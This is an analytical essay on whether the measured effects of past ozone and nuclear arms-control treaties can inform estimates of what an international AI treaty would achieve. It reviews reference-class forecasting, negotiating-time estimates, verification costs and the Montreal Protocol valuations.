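# Using the measured effects of past treaties to estimate what an AI treaty would achieve

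## The inference from past treaties to an AI treaty

Researchers and governments have quantified what some international agreements achieved. For the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the figures include skin cancers avoided and money saved. For nuclear arms-control treaties, the figures are mostly counts of missiles and warheads that states scrapped or never built. Some researchers now propose international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). People judging these proposals would like similar figures in advance, and the older treaties are an obvious place to look for them.

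A foreign minister might ask an analyst how much a compute cap, which limits the computing power a developer may use to train an AI system, would reduce the harm from AI. No treaty of this kind has a track record. The analyst could reason from the details of the case, such as how many companies could train such a system, whether inspectors could count their chips, and what a government would gain by cheating. Alternatively, the analyst could use the effects of agreements on ozone and nuclear weapons as a first guess. The second method is quicker and produces a figure, which is part of its appeal but also a reason to be careful with it.

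### What the ozone and nuclear agreements required

The Montreal Protocol's first controls were modest. The original text, printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required each party to hold its consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and foams) at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. It also restricted trade with countries outside the treaty and gave developing countries with low consumption ten more years to comply. The parties had to review the controls at least every four years, and they later sped up the cuts and extended the treaty to cover nearly 100 chemicals.

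The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 bars states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 from passing on nuclear weapons. It bars all other parties from acquiring them and requires those parties to accept international safeguards on their nuclear material. Every party also promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The text is in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, a page from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA).

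The remaining agreements at first bound only the United States and the Soviet Union. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, lists their terms. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in 1972, one of which limited missile defences. The other stopped the construction of new silos for intercontinental missiles and capped the number of launch tubes on submarines, but it did not limit bombers or the number of warheads. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have capped each side at 2,250 missile launchers and bombers, but it never entered into force.

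The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further and banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 of them by June 1991. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile, which Russia denied.

START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, limited each side to 1,600 deployed delivery vehicles (missiles and bombers) and 6,000 warheads, with on-site inspections. The US Department of Defense called the result the "largest arms control reductions in history", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). Its eventual successor, New START, lowered the warhead limit to 1,550. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no legally binding limits on deployed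 strategic weapons, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026).

### Effects and baselines

A treaty's effects come only partly from its text. A regime is an international agreement together with the rules, bodies and practices that states build on it. The distinction matters a good deal for ozone, because states promised in the 1987 text to halve CFC consumption, and the deeper cuts came from the parties' later decisions. A regime valuation is a numerical estimate of a regime's benefits or drawbacks, measured in money, lives, weapons or risk.

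The effect size of a treaty is the outcome that would have occurred without it minus the outcome that did occur. An analyst can observe only the actual outcome and has to estimate what would have happened without the treaty. This estimate is called the no-treaty baseline.

SALT shows that a treaty's limit can be a poor guide to its effect. The 1972 agreement allowed the United States 710 submarine launch tubes when it had 656, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States could therefore comply and still add 54 tubes, provided it retired as many older launchers. Whether the cap changed anything depends on how many tubes the US Navy would have built without it, which a count of existing tubes does not show.

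### The inside view and the outside view

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, distinguished two kinds of information that a forecaster can use. Singular information is about the case at hand, and distributional information is about how similar cases turned out. For example, a forecast of a novel's sales could use singular information, such as its plot and author, or distributional information, such as how novels usually sell. Forecasters now call these two approaches the inside view and the outside view. The past cases used for an outside view are called the reference class.

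*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) retells a story Kahneman liked to use to illustrate the difference, about a failure of his own. He had joined a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel, and the members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. He had known this when the team made its guess but had not thought to use it. The team carried on regardless and finished eight years later.

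Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a three-step procedure: choose a class of similar past projects, establish the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in that distribution. For British road schemes, the class contained 172 completed projects. Half of comparable roads could be expected to exceed their budgets by more than 15 per cent, and a fifth by more than 32 per cent. A planner who estimates that a motorway will cost £100 million and accepts a one-in-five risk of overspending should therefore budget £132 million. The planner does not need to predict the specific causes of an overrun, such as a strike or soft ground.

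A prior is the probability or estimate someone holds before considering evidence specific to the case. Kahneman and Tversky point out that this is not the same as distributional information, which is data on how similar cases turned out, whenever someone learns it. An analyst who had worked on AI for ten years before studying the ozone treaty would already have a prior from that work. Still, priors often come from an outside view, and that is the source proposed here.

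The two views then have to meet somewhere. Kahneman and Tversky's rule is that a forecast should lie between the class average and the forecaster's own impression of the case, and that it should lie closer to the average the less predictable the outcome is. In symbols:

estimate = class average + *r* × (own impression − class average)

The value of *r* runs from 0, if impressions of this sort predict nothing, to 1, if they predict perfectly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that past treaties reduced the harm they addressed by 50 per cent on average, and that the analyst's own study of the compute cap suggests 10 per cent. The estimate is then 18 per cent if *r* is 0.8 and 42 per cent if *r* is 0.2. Nobody has a record of past forecasts about AI treaties from which to calculate *r*, and a cautious analyst would probably set it low. But a low *r* makes the estimate depend almost entirely on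 the class average, so a badly chosen class distorts the estimate most when the analyst has the least reliable evidence to correct it.

### Five quantities a past treaty might inform

The minister asked how much a compute cap would reduce harm. Past treaties provide evidence on at least five quantities, only some of which are relevant to that question.

1. The chance that states reach an agreement. The relevant record includes the failures: START II, signed in 1993, won the approval of both the US Senate and the Russian parliament and still never took effect.
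2. The time it takes. AI forecasters have already drawn on past treaties for this quantity. The SALT talks opened in November 1969 and produced agreements by May 1972. President Reagan first proposed START I in the early 1980s, the two sides signed it in 1991, it entered into force in 1994, and they completed the cuts in 2001.
3. Compliance, meaning how far the parties do what they promised and whether others can detect it when they do not.
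4. The effect on the harm, given compliance. This is the effect size proper, and it depends on whether the treaty restricts the thing that causes the harm.
5. The value of that effect, in money or some other common unit. A benefit-cost ratio, which is total benefits divided by total costs, belongs here.

Evidence on one of these quantities can be good while evidence on the next is missing. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied the third. He found that the strongest widely used verification system in each of three groups of nuclear treaties had no known major failure, although weaker predecessors had missed secret nuclear facilities. From this he argued that, with enough preparation, checking compliance with rules on large-scale AI training could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear treaties. He left open whether an AI treaty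 would be desirable. His findings on the third quantity are not evidence about the fourth, so they do not show that an AI treaty would prevent much harm.

SALT II was never ratified, but both governments pledged to keep to its terms. In 1986 Reagan said that the treaty would no longer guide American decisions. An analyst who counted only ratified treaties would miss any restraint that SALT II produced before then.

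A rough calculation multiplies the quantities. If the chance of an agreement is 30 per cent, the parties carry out 80 per cent of what they promise, and full compliance would halve the harm, then the expected reduction is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 12 per cent (the numbers are again invented). The longer the treaty takes to start working, the less of the harm is still to come. Real cases are less tidy, because a small amount of cheating can undo most of the benefit of some treaties and hardly affect others. Reading a regime valuation as a forecast amounts to setting the chance of an agreement to 1, because the valuation describes a treaty that states did conclude.

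### The argument in six premises

Set out in full, the inference from past treaties to an AI treaty needs something like the following.

1. Researchers have measured the effects of past treaties on a usable scale.
2. The treaties caused those effects.
3. An analyst can choose a suitable reference class without arbitrariness.
4. The class holds enough cases to support an estimate.
5. AI resembles the class in the respects that matter.
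6. The quantity that researchers measured carries over from the old problem to the new one.

If all six premises hold, the measured effects of past treaties give a reasonable prior for the effect of an AI treaty. The fifth and sixth premises overlap, and a weak version of the fourth could be enough for a very rough prior. But an analyst who drops any premise entirely needs to explain what replaces it.

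Flyvbjerg's motorway is a useful comparison because the corresponding premises are mostly easy to accept in that case. Cost overruns are measured as percentages at constant prices, and statistical tests helped to decide which kinds of project belong together. The sample includes 172 roads, a new motorway is much like an old one, and a percentage applies to large and small budgets alike.

The second premise has no real counterpart in the road case. A road's cost overrun is the final cost minus the budget, and both figures are on file. Measuring a treaty's effect requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the treaty, which nobody observed. In the autumn of 1991, the American and Soviet presidents each announced deep cuts in short-range nuclear weapons without any treaty. The Arms Control Association estimates that these cuts removed 5,000 deployed warheads on the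 American side and 13,000 on the Russian side, though there is real doubt about how fully Russia carried out its pledges. Because such large cuts were made without a treaty, it is harder to say how many of the warheads removed under START I would have been removed anyway.

The consequences also differ depending on which premise fails. If the second is partly false, the analyst can scale the estimate down and still use it. Problems with the third or fourth widen the range of plausible answers, which may be very wide because the choice of agreements is itself disputed. A failure of the sixth is worse, because the estimate then has no meaning for AI, even if it was measured carefully for ozone.

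### The case for trying

Inference from past treaties can go wrong in many ways, but reasoning about AI without them has a poor record as a method. Kahneman and Tversky report that experts and laymen alike rely on information about the specific case, even when it is scanty and unreliable. This habit gets stronger the more unusual a problem seems, and AI seems very unusual to most people who work on it.

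Even a little outside information appears to reduce overconfidence. In one study that Flyvbjerg describes, new college students expected on average to do better than 84 per cent of their peers. A second group first had to answer questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores. Their average expectation was 20 per cent lower, though still overconfident.

Flyvbjerg also gives a political reason to start a forecast from recorded outcomes. Promoters of large projects often deliberately overstate benefits and understate costs to win funding, and this method leaves them less room to do so. Advocates and opponents of an AI treaty have similar motives to skew forecasts. With the record of past treaties, a minister could at least ask either side why this one should do so much better or worse.

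None of this makes the outside view reliable for AI. Kahneman and Tversky claimed only that knowing the distribution of outcomes in similar cases gives some protection against completely unrealistic predictions, and they noted that nobody had yet systematically evaluated their procedure. Flyvbjerg concedes that the method can miss outcomes more extreme than any in the record, and that a good reference class is hard to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. Both problems apply to AI, since it is a new technology and much of the worry about it concerns harms without precedent.

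Kahneman and Tversky suggested comparing a different quantity when comparable cases are scarce. The costs of developing two unrelated products may have nothing in common, but the percentages by which the projects exceed their budgets can still be worth comparing, because over-optimistic planning is common to both. The equivalent for treaties would be to compare the share of the baseline harm each agreement removed, instead of measuring effects in dollars and lives.

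## What AI governance analysts have taken from past treaties

AI governance researchers often cite past treaties, some to show that states can agree to restrain a dangerous technology. Others study how the drafters handled inspections, voting and withdrawal. A few have used the dates of past negotiations to estimate how long a new one would take. A search of work published up to October 2026 found none that applied the measured effect of a past treaty, or its benefit-cost ratio, to an agreement on AI.

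### Proof that agreements are possible

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presented a draft treaty that would ban large AI training runs and restrict AI research. He argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would threaten people everywhere no matter who built it. He cited the American–Soviet arms agreements, the NPT, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol in response to the many people who find such a ban unthinkable. He said states had done similar things before, but warned against inferring that an AI treaty would be easy.

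An argument of this kind needs only one good precedent. The INF Treaty alone shows that rival powers can agree to let foreign inspectors near their missiles, however many other treaties failed. To estimate what treaties achieve, analysts would have to count the failures too.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists precedents article by article. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The annotations to that article cite START I, which capped warheads and delivery vehicles, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which listed by name the ships its parties had to scrap. Governments have evidently accepted numerical limits on things they valued. But these precedents don't help in choosing 10²⁴ over another number, and the drafters describe their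 thresholds as best guesses.

Scher also compared the size of the AI industry with that of the industry regulated by the ozone treaty, and his figures show how easily such comparisons go wrong. He put the market for CFCs around the time of the Montreal Protocol at about $10 billion and the stock of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, at $4 trillion, which is 400 times as much. He guessed that the AI industry was about one and a half orders of magnitude larger, or roughly thirty times the size. His guess is probably closer than the ratio of 400, because market size normally means a year's sales, while a stock's price reflects the profits investors expect over many years.

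### Lessons about design

Much of what AI governance analysts have taken from past treaties concerns how to write and run an agreement. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five arrangements: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities; the START treaties; the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons; the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and related technology; and the Biological Weapons Convention. For each, the paper describes its purpose, its powers, who governed it and what happened when a member broke the rules.

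Wasil and colleagues' main conclusion was that an AI agreement would need strong verification. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. The agencies that monitor the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties can send inspectors, and Wasil and colleagues consider this power vital to the agencies.

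Wasil and colleagues describe non-compliance under all five arrangements, with or without inspections, so the contrast between them is less clear than it looks. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, revealed Iran's secret nuclear programme. IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had broken its obligations. In an AI treaty too, inspections may therefore matter as much for settling accusations as for discovering violations. These cases cannot be used to estimate how much cheating inspections prevent, because nobody knows which states would have cheated without them.

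Baker advised governments to begin with a limited verification system for AI chips, with legal powers that they could extend quickly if the political will appeared, because he found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems had weaker predecessors. The IAEA's basic safeguards repeatedly missed secret facilities, including those of Iraq, Libya and Syria, because their designers had concentrated on sites that states declared. After Iraq nearly built a bomb despite these safeguards, governments gave inspectors much wider powers.

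Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asked how a compute cap should end. He surveyed past treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and ozone, and found none that specified conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. Most of their exit clauses dealt with a single state leaving early. For AI he adapted the design of the Vienna Convention, which preceded the Montreal Protocol. Its parties were too uncertain to commit to specific cuts, so they promised research and left the cuts for later. Finke reversed the order because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned. Under his scheme the cap would apply immediately, and a new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing it.

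Other analysts have drawn smaller lessons from past treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the INF Treaty as evidence that an agreement of unlimited duration can still collapse when a party withdraws. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites Hoffman and colleagues' finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. That finding comes from measured effects, but the paper uses only its direction, not the size of the effects, to make a point about incentives.

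### Why lessons survive differences that numbers do not

People often object to comparing AI with nuclear weapons because AI is a general-purpose technology, private companies build it, and software is harder to detect than uranium. The fullest reply is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. It sorts them by problem: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. Its central finding is that researchers use the analogy in several ways that do not require the two technologies to be closely alike.

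Analysts have borrowed concepts from nuclear history. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states deter each other from seeking dominance through AI because each could attack the other's AI infrastructure. Analysts have also drawn warnings from nuclear history. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz reviews, concluded that rivals will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Because governments once seriously discussed plans like Baruch's, it is also easier to propose something equally ambitious for AI.

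Hatz adds that differences can also be instructive, because researchers can learn from finding out why a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI. Many of the works she reviews cite such differences when criticising the idea of an "IAEA for AI", and some conclude that governments should monitor chips, which are physical objects, instead of software.

This is a good defence of lessons, but not of numerical estimates. A lesson comes with reasons, and a reader can check whether they apply to the new case. The warning from the Baruch Plan depends on rivals resenting a permanent disadvantage, which seems as likely with AI as it was with uranium. Suppose instead that an analyst starts with an effect size, such as a nuclear treaty cutting the number of warheads by 40 per cent (an invented figure) compared with its no-treaty baseline. If the analyst then learns that AI developers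 are harder to monitor than missile bases, that is a useful warning about monitoring. It also means that 40 per cent is the wrong figure for AI, but the analyst still doesn't know the right one.

The 40 per cent figure is neither an upper nor a lower limit for AI, because the differences Scher lists make restraint harder in some ways and easier in others. He notes that companies own most AI systems, that people do not yet universally see AI as dangerous, and that the expected profits are enormous, all of which make restraint harder. But he also argues that a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals conflict with human interests, would kill its makers along with everyone else, whereas a nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage. Anyone who accepts this argument has a stronger reason for restraint with AI than with nuclear weapons.

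Hatz reports two further limitations that researchers in this field have acknowledged. Ord notes that history provides no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that the nuclear case is a sample of one. A warning can still be valid despite these limitations, since one failure is enough to show that something can go wrong. The limitations are much more serious for an estimate of a treaty's effect size, which depends on what would have happened without the treaty.

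### How long an agreement takes

Negotiating time is easier to compare between past treaties and an AI treaty than most quantities. Anyone can look up when talks began and when governments signed, without estimating what would have happened if there had been no treaty, and the unit is the same for missiles and AI. Analysts have used past treaties to forecast negotiating time.

Oliver Guest made the most explicit attempt in 2023, for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He considered an agreement that would include the United States and China and prohibit training runs with a high likelihood of producing powerful misaligned AI. Inspections and mechanisms built into chips would verify compliance. Guest expected no such agreement until policymakers, and probably the public, were so concerned about extreme risks that drastic measures became possible. He called this a "risk awareness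 moment" and asked how long after it governments would sign.

He began with the outside view. He chose five reference classes, gave each a weight, and averaged their mean negotiating times. The last two columns of the table show how much each class adds to the average and which period its times cover.

| Reference class | Weight | Mean time (years) | Adds to average (years) | Period measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
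| Strategic nuclear arms agreements between the US and the USSR or Russia | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 | Start of formal talks to signature |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons (SALT I, INF, NPT) | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 | Start of formal talks to signature |
| IAEA safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 | Country's entry into the NPT to the agreement's entry into force |
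| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 | First written proposal to signature |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 proposed by a great power | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 | First written proposal to signature |

The contributions add up to 4.54, which Guest rounded to 4.5 years. This estimate depends much more on which classes he included than on how he weighted them. Weighting the five classes equally gives 4.56 years. Leaving out the safeguards agreements, which carry a fifth of the weight but supply about two-fifths of the total, lowers the estimate to about 3.3 years (2.66 divided by the remaining weight of 0.8).

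One reason to include safeguards agreements is that they set the terms on which inspectors enter a country's nuclear facilities, and an AI agreement with serious verification would need similar terms. However, the 9.4 years start when a country joined the NPT, which could be well before it began to negotiate with the IAEA, and run until the agreement took effect. The figures for the other four classes stop at signature. Guest was forecasting the time to signature, so the safeguards figure probably overstates it.

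He then adjusted for the details of the case. His main reason for expecting a faster negotiation was that frightened governments would hurry. He also thought that AI itself might help negotiators find compromises, and that researchers could do preparatory work. Against this, AI is somewhat harder to verify than many of the things the older agreements covered, and international agreements seem to have become rarer since the Cold War. His final estimate was four years, with a 90 per cent interval of two to eight.

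Together, these adjustments moved the estimate by half a year, while dropping the safeguards class would have moved the starting point by 1.2 years. The choice of reference class therefore mattered more than everything Guest thought was special about AI, much as one would expect from Kahneman and Tversky's rule.

Guest acknowledged that some agreements belong to more than one class. SALT I, for instance, falls under both of the first two rows. His method treated the classes as independent, which made the times look less varied than they really were. He calculated that 90 per cent of the weighted distribution lay between 2.1 and 9.4 years, but warned that these numbers were not meaningful in themselves. He used his judgement to allow for the problem when he set his own interval, and admitted that this felt dubious.

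The table also contains only agreements that states concluded. Guest looked hard for a dataset showing how often proposed agreements come about, found none, and was more than 90 per cent confident that nobody had published a good one. He therefore estimated the chance of serious negotiations from his own judgement, assuming that policymakers and the public were already alarmed and that at least ten people were working full-time to promote the agreement. He gave a 60 per cent chance that the United States and some of its allies would settle informally on what they wanted and, if so, a 70 per cent chance that serious talks with China would follow. Multiplying these gives 42 per cent, which he rounded to 40.

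His forecast combines an outside view of how long an agreement takes with an inside view of how likely states are to attempt one. He mostly did not try to assess how beneficial or harmful the agreement would be, though he said in a note that he believed it would be very beneficial. So the most careful use of past treaties in AI forecasting does not address the minister's question.

Finke used a reference class in the opposite order. He first asked how much notice a state should give before leaving an agreement that caps computing power. He imagined that a country outside the agreement had acquired enough chips to match the leading members and was starting to build a data centre to house them. The members would need time to respond, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre had taken around four months, so he recommended four months' notice. He then compared this with the notice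 periods in 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau had analysed, and it fell at the 28th percentile.

The comparison shows that four months would be shorter than usual but not extreme. Whether that is long enough depends on how fast companies can build data centres, which the comparison doesn't measure. Finke seems to have given precedent this limited role throughout, since he ranked it last among the four qualities he wanted in conditions for relaxing a cap.

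### What happened to the four-year estimate

In a follow-up report from the Bristol AI Safety Centre, a researcher examined whether there would be enough time for the agreement Guest described. The researcher first guessed that negotiations could finish within one or two years of a risk awareness moment, but adopted Guest's estimate of four years because Guest had studied the matter more thoroughly. This is a reasonable way to use an outside view, but it means that the doubtful safeguards class influenced a second forecast.

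The report gave a 44 per cent chance that American policymakers were already experiencing such a moment, and a 57 per cent chance for their Chinese counterparts (54 per cent in its summary). It gave a 60 per cent chance that the moment would come by 2026 if it had not already. For the United States, these figures imply about a 78 per cent chance that the moment would have come by 2026 (0.44 + 0.56 × 0.60 = 0.776).

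It is hard to say whether that forecast was right, because the definition of a risk awareness moment does not specify how much concern is enough. Such a moment makes extreme measures possible but not inevitable, so the absence of a treaty does not show that it never came. Finke reports that at the 2026 World Economic Forum the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two leading AI companies, both favoured slower development but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. This shows concern among executives, but the Bristol forecast was about policymakers. Finke also says that efforts to reach an agreement are still at a very early stage.

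The four-year estimate has not been properly tested either. It implies that governments would sign in about 2027 if the moment came in 2023, or in about 2030 if it came in 2026. Guest's interval is wide enough to include even a treaty signed in 2031 if the moment came in 2023.

Both forecasts may be too optimistic about what happens after signature. Guest thought it about 70 per cent likely that within six months the agreement would be fully in force or states would be informally following most of it. He conceded he had not looked at how long states generally take to set up verification. The Bristol report cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as an example of a verification body starting work soon after a treaty took effect. But governments signed that convention in January 1993, and it did not enter into force until April 1997. That gap was slightly longer than Guest forecast for the whole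 AI negotiation.

The report finally estimated at least a 40 per cent chance that an agreement would be in place in time to be useful. This estimate depended on when AI would transform the economy, which the report took from a 2023 literature review with a median date of 2045. A much earlier date would lower the estimate, even if the four years are correct.

### Effects, costs and benefits

Of these works, the Bristol report also comes closest to forecasting an AI treaty's effect. The researcher estimated a 75 per cent probability that an international body "could significantly delay timelines" for transformative AI if it could make chip manufacturers build in recording mechanisms, punish unauthorised training and limit the supply of computing power. This is a judgement about the proposed controls and is not based on any past treaty. The figure is not an estimate of how long the delay would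 be or how much harm it would prevent.

Scher argues similarly that his draft treaty would work. Large data centres use as much electricity as a town, which makes them hard to hide, and he believes that roughly three factories make the central component of most AI chips. Inspectors could therefore track new chips as they leave the factory. He is less sure about small data centres and about enforcing a ban on research. This reasoning is entirely about AI. Scher draws on older treaties earlier in his argument, but he doesn't use them to estimate what his own treaty would achieve.

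Writers on AI cite figures from past treaties, but to support conclusions other than how much an AI treaty would achieve. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, for instance, cites the 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty as evidence that states can verify an agreement on a technology that threatens human survival. To estimate an AI treaty's effect from these figures, an analyst would have to say what a destroyed missile corresponds to in AI, which the article does not attempt. The annotated draft treaty comes closer to a claim about effect. It notes that people generally credit the NPT with keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been, but it does not estimate how much lower.

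Baker made the nearest numerical comparison that the search turned up, and it concerns costs. He wanted to know whether inspecting AI chips would burden states more than the nuclear inspections they already accept. He assumed that inspectors would check chips at random, and used a standard sampling formula to find how many they would need to examine in a year:

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *M*/*N*)

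Here *p* is the desired probability of catching a violation, *M* is the number of chips a violator would need, and *N* is the total number of chips that inspectors sample from. Baker set *p* at 90 per cent and *N* at 2.5 billion, far above chip production at the time. If a violation takes 100,000 chips, inspectors must examine about 58,000 a year. If it takes only 10,000, they must examine about 580,000, because the violator's chips are a smaller share of the total. For comparison, he estimated that the IAEA examines some 140,000 items a year in its inventories of nuclear material.

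Baker also compared the output lost when inspections interrupt work. For nuclear power he assumed that each facility lost two days a year, a loss of about 0.002 per cent of gross world product. For AI he made the deliberately pessimistic assumption that chips accounted for the whole world economy, and got 0.006 per cent. On each of his measures, the burden of AI inspections was either lower than that of IAEA inspections or less than ten times as large. He called these calculations extremely rough and warned readers not to treat them as robust predictions.

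Baker estimated the AI costs from assumptions about chips and used the IAEA only as a benchmark for what governments have tolerated. This is sounder than using an old regime's benefits to predict those of an AI treaty, because his estimate would stay the same even if the IAEA had prevented no proliferation. But the estimate covers only the direct costs of inspection, leaving out the harm avoided and the economic gains that countries would give up under a compute cap, which could be far larger than the inspection costs.

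Economists and policy researchers have also weighed the costs and benefits of reducing AI risk without starting from treaties. In October 2025, RAND, an American research institute, published a report on what must be true for measures against AI risks to justify their costs. The summary on RAND's website mentions no past agreement. The economist Charles Jones's model of how much to spend on reducing AI risk doesn't rely on any treaty's record either.

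The search could have missed something, particularly unpublished government analysis. But forecasts of negotiating time exist and forecasts of effect apparently do not, because effects are harder to estimate from past treaties. Guest could assemble his classes from the dates on which states proposed, signed and joined agreements. To forecast effects, he would have needed an estimate of what would have happened without each agreement, in a unit that also made sense for AI.

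## What the ozone and arms-control figures measure

Economists have estimated the value of the Montreal Protocol in dollars several times, and American budget analysts have estimated the cost of the larger nuclear arsenal that the United States might build without New START. These dollar figures are not directly comparable, because most of the ozone total is a value placed on avoided illness and death, while the nuclear total is the cost of missiles, submarines and bombers.

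### The main valuations

In May 1987, four months before governments signed the protocol, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that freezing CFC use and then cutting it by 20 per cent would prevent about 992,900 deaths from skin cancer in the United States (Moore 1987, *Ozone Background Paper*). Moore valued these lives at $1,328 billion and put the cost of the controls at no more than $13 billion, a benefit-cost ratio of about 100.

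The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a much longer assessment, its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), when it wrote the rules to carry out the treaty in American law. The analysis compares seven sets of controls with a future in which nobody restricts the chemicals. It values the skin cancers avoided among Americans born before 2075 at between $1.4 trillion and $3.5 trillion, depending on the controls. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, reproduces EPA totals for the treaty itself of $3,575 billion in benefits to the United States and $21 billion in costs, a ratio of 170.

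The usual source for the treaty's worldwide benefits and costs is *Montreal Protocol, 1987-1997*, a study that Environment Canada published for the treaty's tenth anniversary. Sunstein's global table, which builds on that study, shows benefits totaling $1,131 billion and costs of $235 billion, a ratio of 4.8. He gives the net benefit as more than $900 billion, though the figures in his table give $896 billion.

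The arms-control figures come from the Congressional Budget Office's *The Potential Costs of Expanding U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2020), which estimates what the Department of Defense would spend if New START lapsed and the United States expanded its forces to the levels in earlier treaties. The estimates range from nothing to $439 billion, plus up to $28 billion a year in running costs.

| Source | Quantity (billions) | Unit | Period | Population | Baseline | What counts as a cost |
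|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore | Benefit 1,328; cost at most 13 | 1987 dollars | Deaths among people born up to 2075 | United States | Projected ozone loss without the cuts | Cost of controls, from the higher EPA estimate |
| EPA | Benefit 1,400 to 3,500 (skin cancer only) | Dollars at present value | Lifetimes of people born before 2075 | United States | No controls; use grows until 2050 | Extra resources needed to supply the same goods |
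| EPA totals in Sunstein | Benefit 3,575; cost 21 | 1985 dollars | Deaths up to 2165 | United States | No controls | US cost of carrying out the treaty |
| Environment Canada, with Sunstein's additions | Benefit 1,131; cost 235 | Dollars | 1987 to 2060 | World | No controls; use grows at its historical rate | Added cost of the controls |
| Congressional Budget Office | Spending of 0 to 439, plus 0 to 28 a year | 2020 dollars | Several decades | US Department of Defense | Forces already planned in 2020 | Buying and running extra missiles, submarines and bombers |

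The ratios of 170 and 4.8 for the same treaty probably differ mainly because the studies cover different periods. In the EPA projections that Sunstein reports, the ozone layer without controls would be 15.7 per cent thinner by 2050 and 50 per cent thinner by 2100, so a study that stops in 2060 misses most of the damage. Environment Canada (1997) chose 2060 because the holes discovered in the 1980s would probably have closed by roughly then under the treaty, but without the treaty the harm would still have been growing.

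The death counts differ even more. Sunstein's global table lists 333,500 skin cancer deaths avoided. The figure for the EPA's strictest option is 3.7 million in the United States alone, about eleven times as many in a small fraction of the world's population. The EPA's longer period must explain much of the gap, since it covers the whole lives of people born as late as 2074. It is hard to tell whether it explains all of the gap without rerunning both models.

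All of these figures are also forecasts. The American ones date from before the treaty took effect in 1989, and the Canadian study appeared when only ten of the years it covered had passed. Sunstein notes that the costs later turned out lower than expected, because companies found cheaper substitutes. The inference's first premise, that researchers have measured what past treaties did, is therefore only partly true even of ozone, since researchers can measure how much CFC use fell but their figures for lives and money come from models.

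### How analysts priced illness and death

To produce its estimate, the EPA projected the use of CFCs and halons (related chemicals found in fire extinguishers) with and without controls. For each case, it calculated how much ozone the chemicals would destroy, how much more ultraviolet light would reach the ground, and how many more people would develop skin cancer. It then estimated how many of these cancers would be fatal and multiplied the deaths by the value of a statistical life.

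This value is based on what people pay to reduce small risks of death, not on what they would accept in exchange for certain death. Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay $610 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $6.1 million, and on average one death would be prevented. Sunstein writes in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* that the EPA used a figure of $6.1 million at the time, and that it came from real-world markets, such as the market for safer products.

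The ozone valuations imply much lower sums per death avoided. Dividing Moore's estimated benefit by his estimate of deaths avoided gives about $1.3 million, and the same calculation for Sunstein's global table gives $1.0 million. Older prices explain some of the gap, and discounting explains more of it because most of these deaths lay decades ahead.

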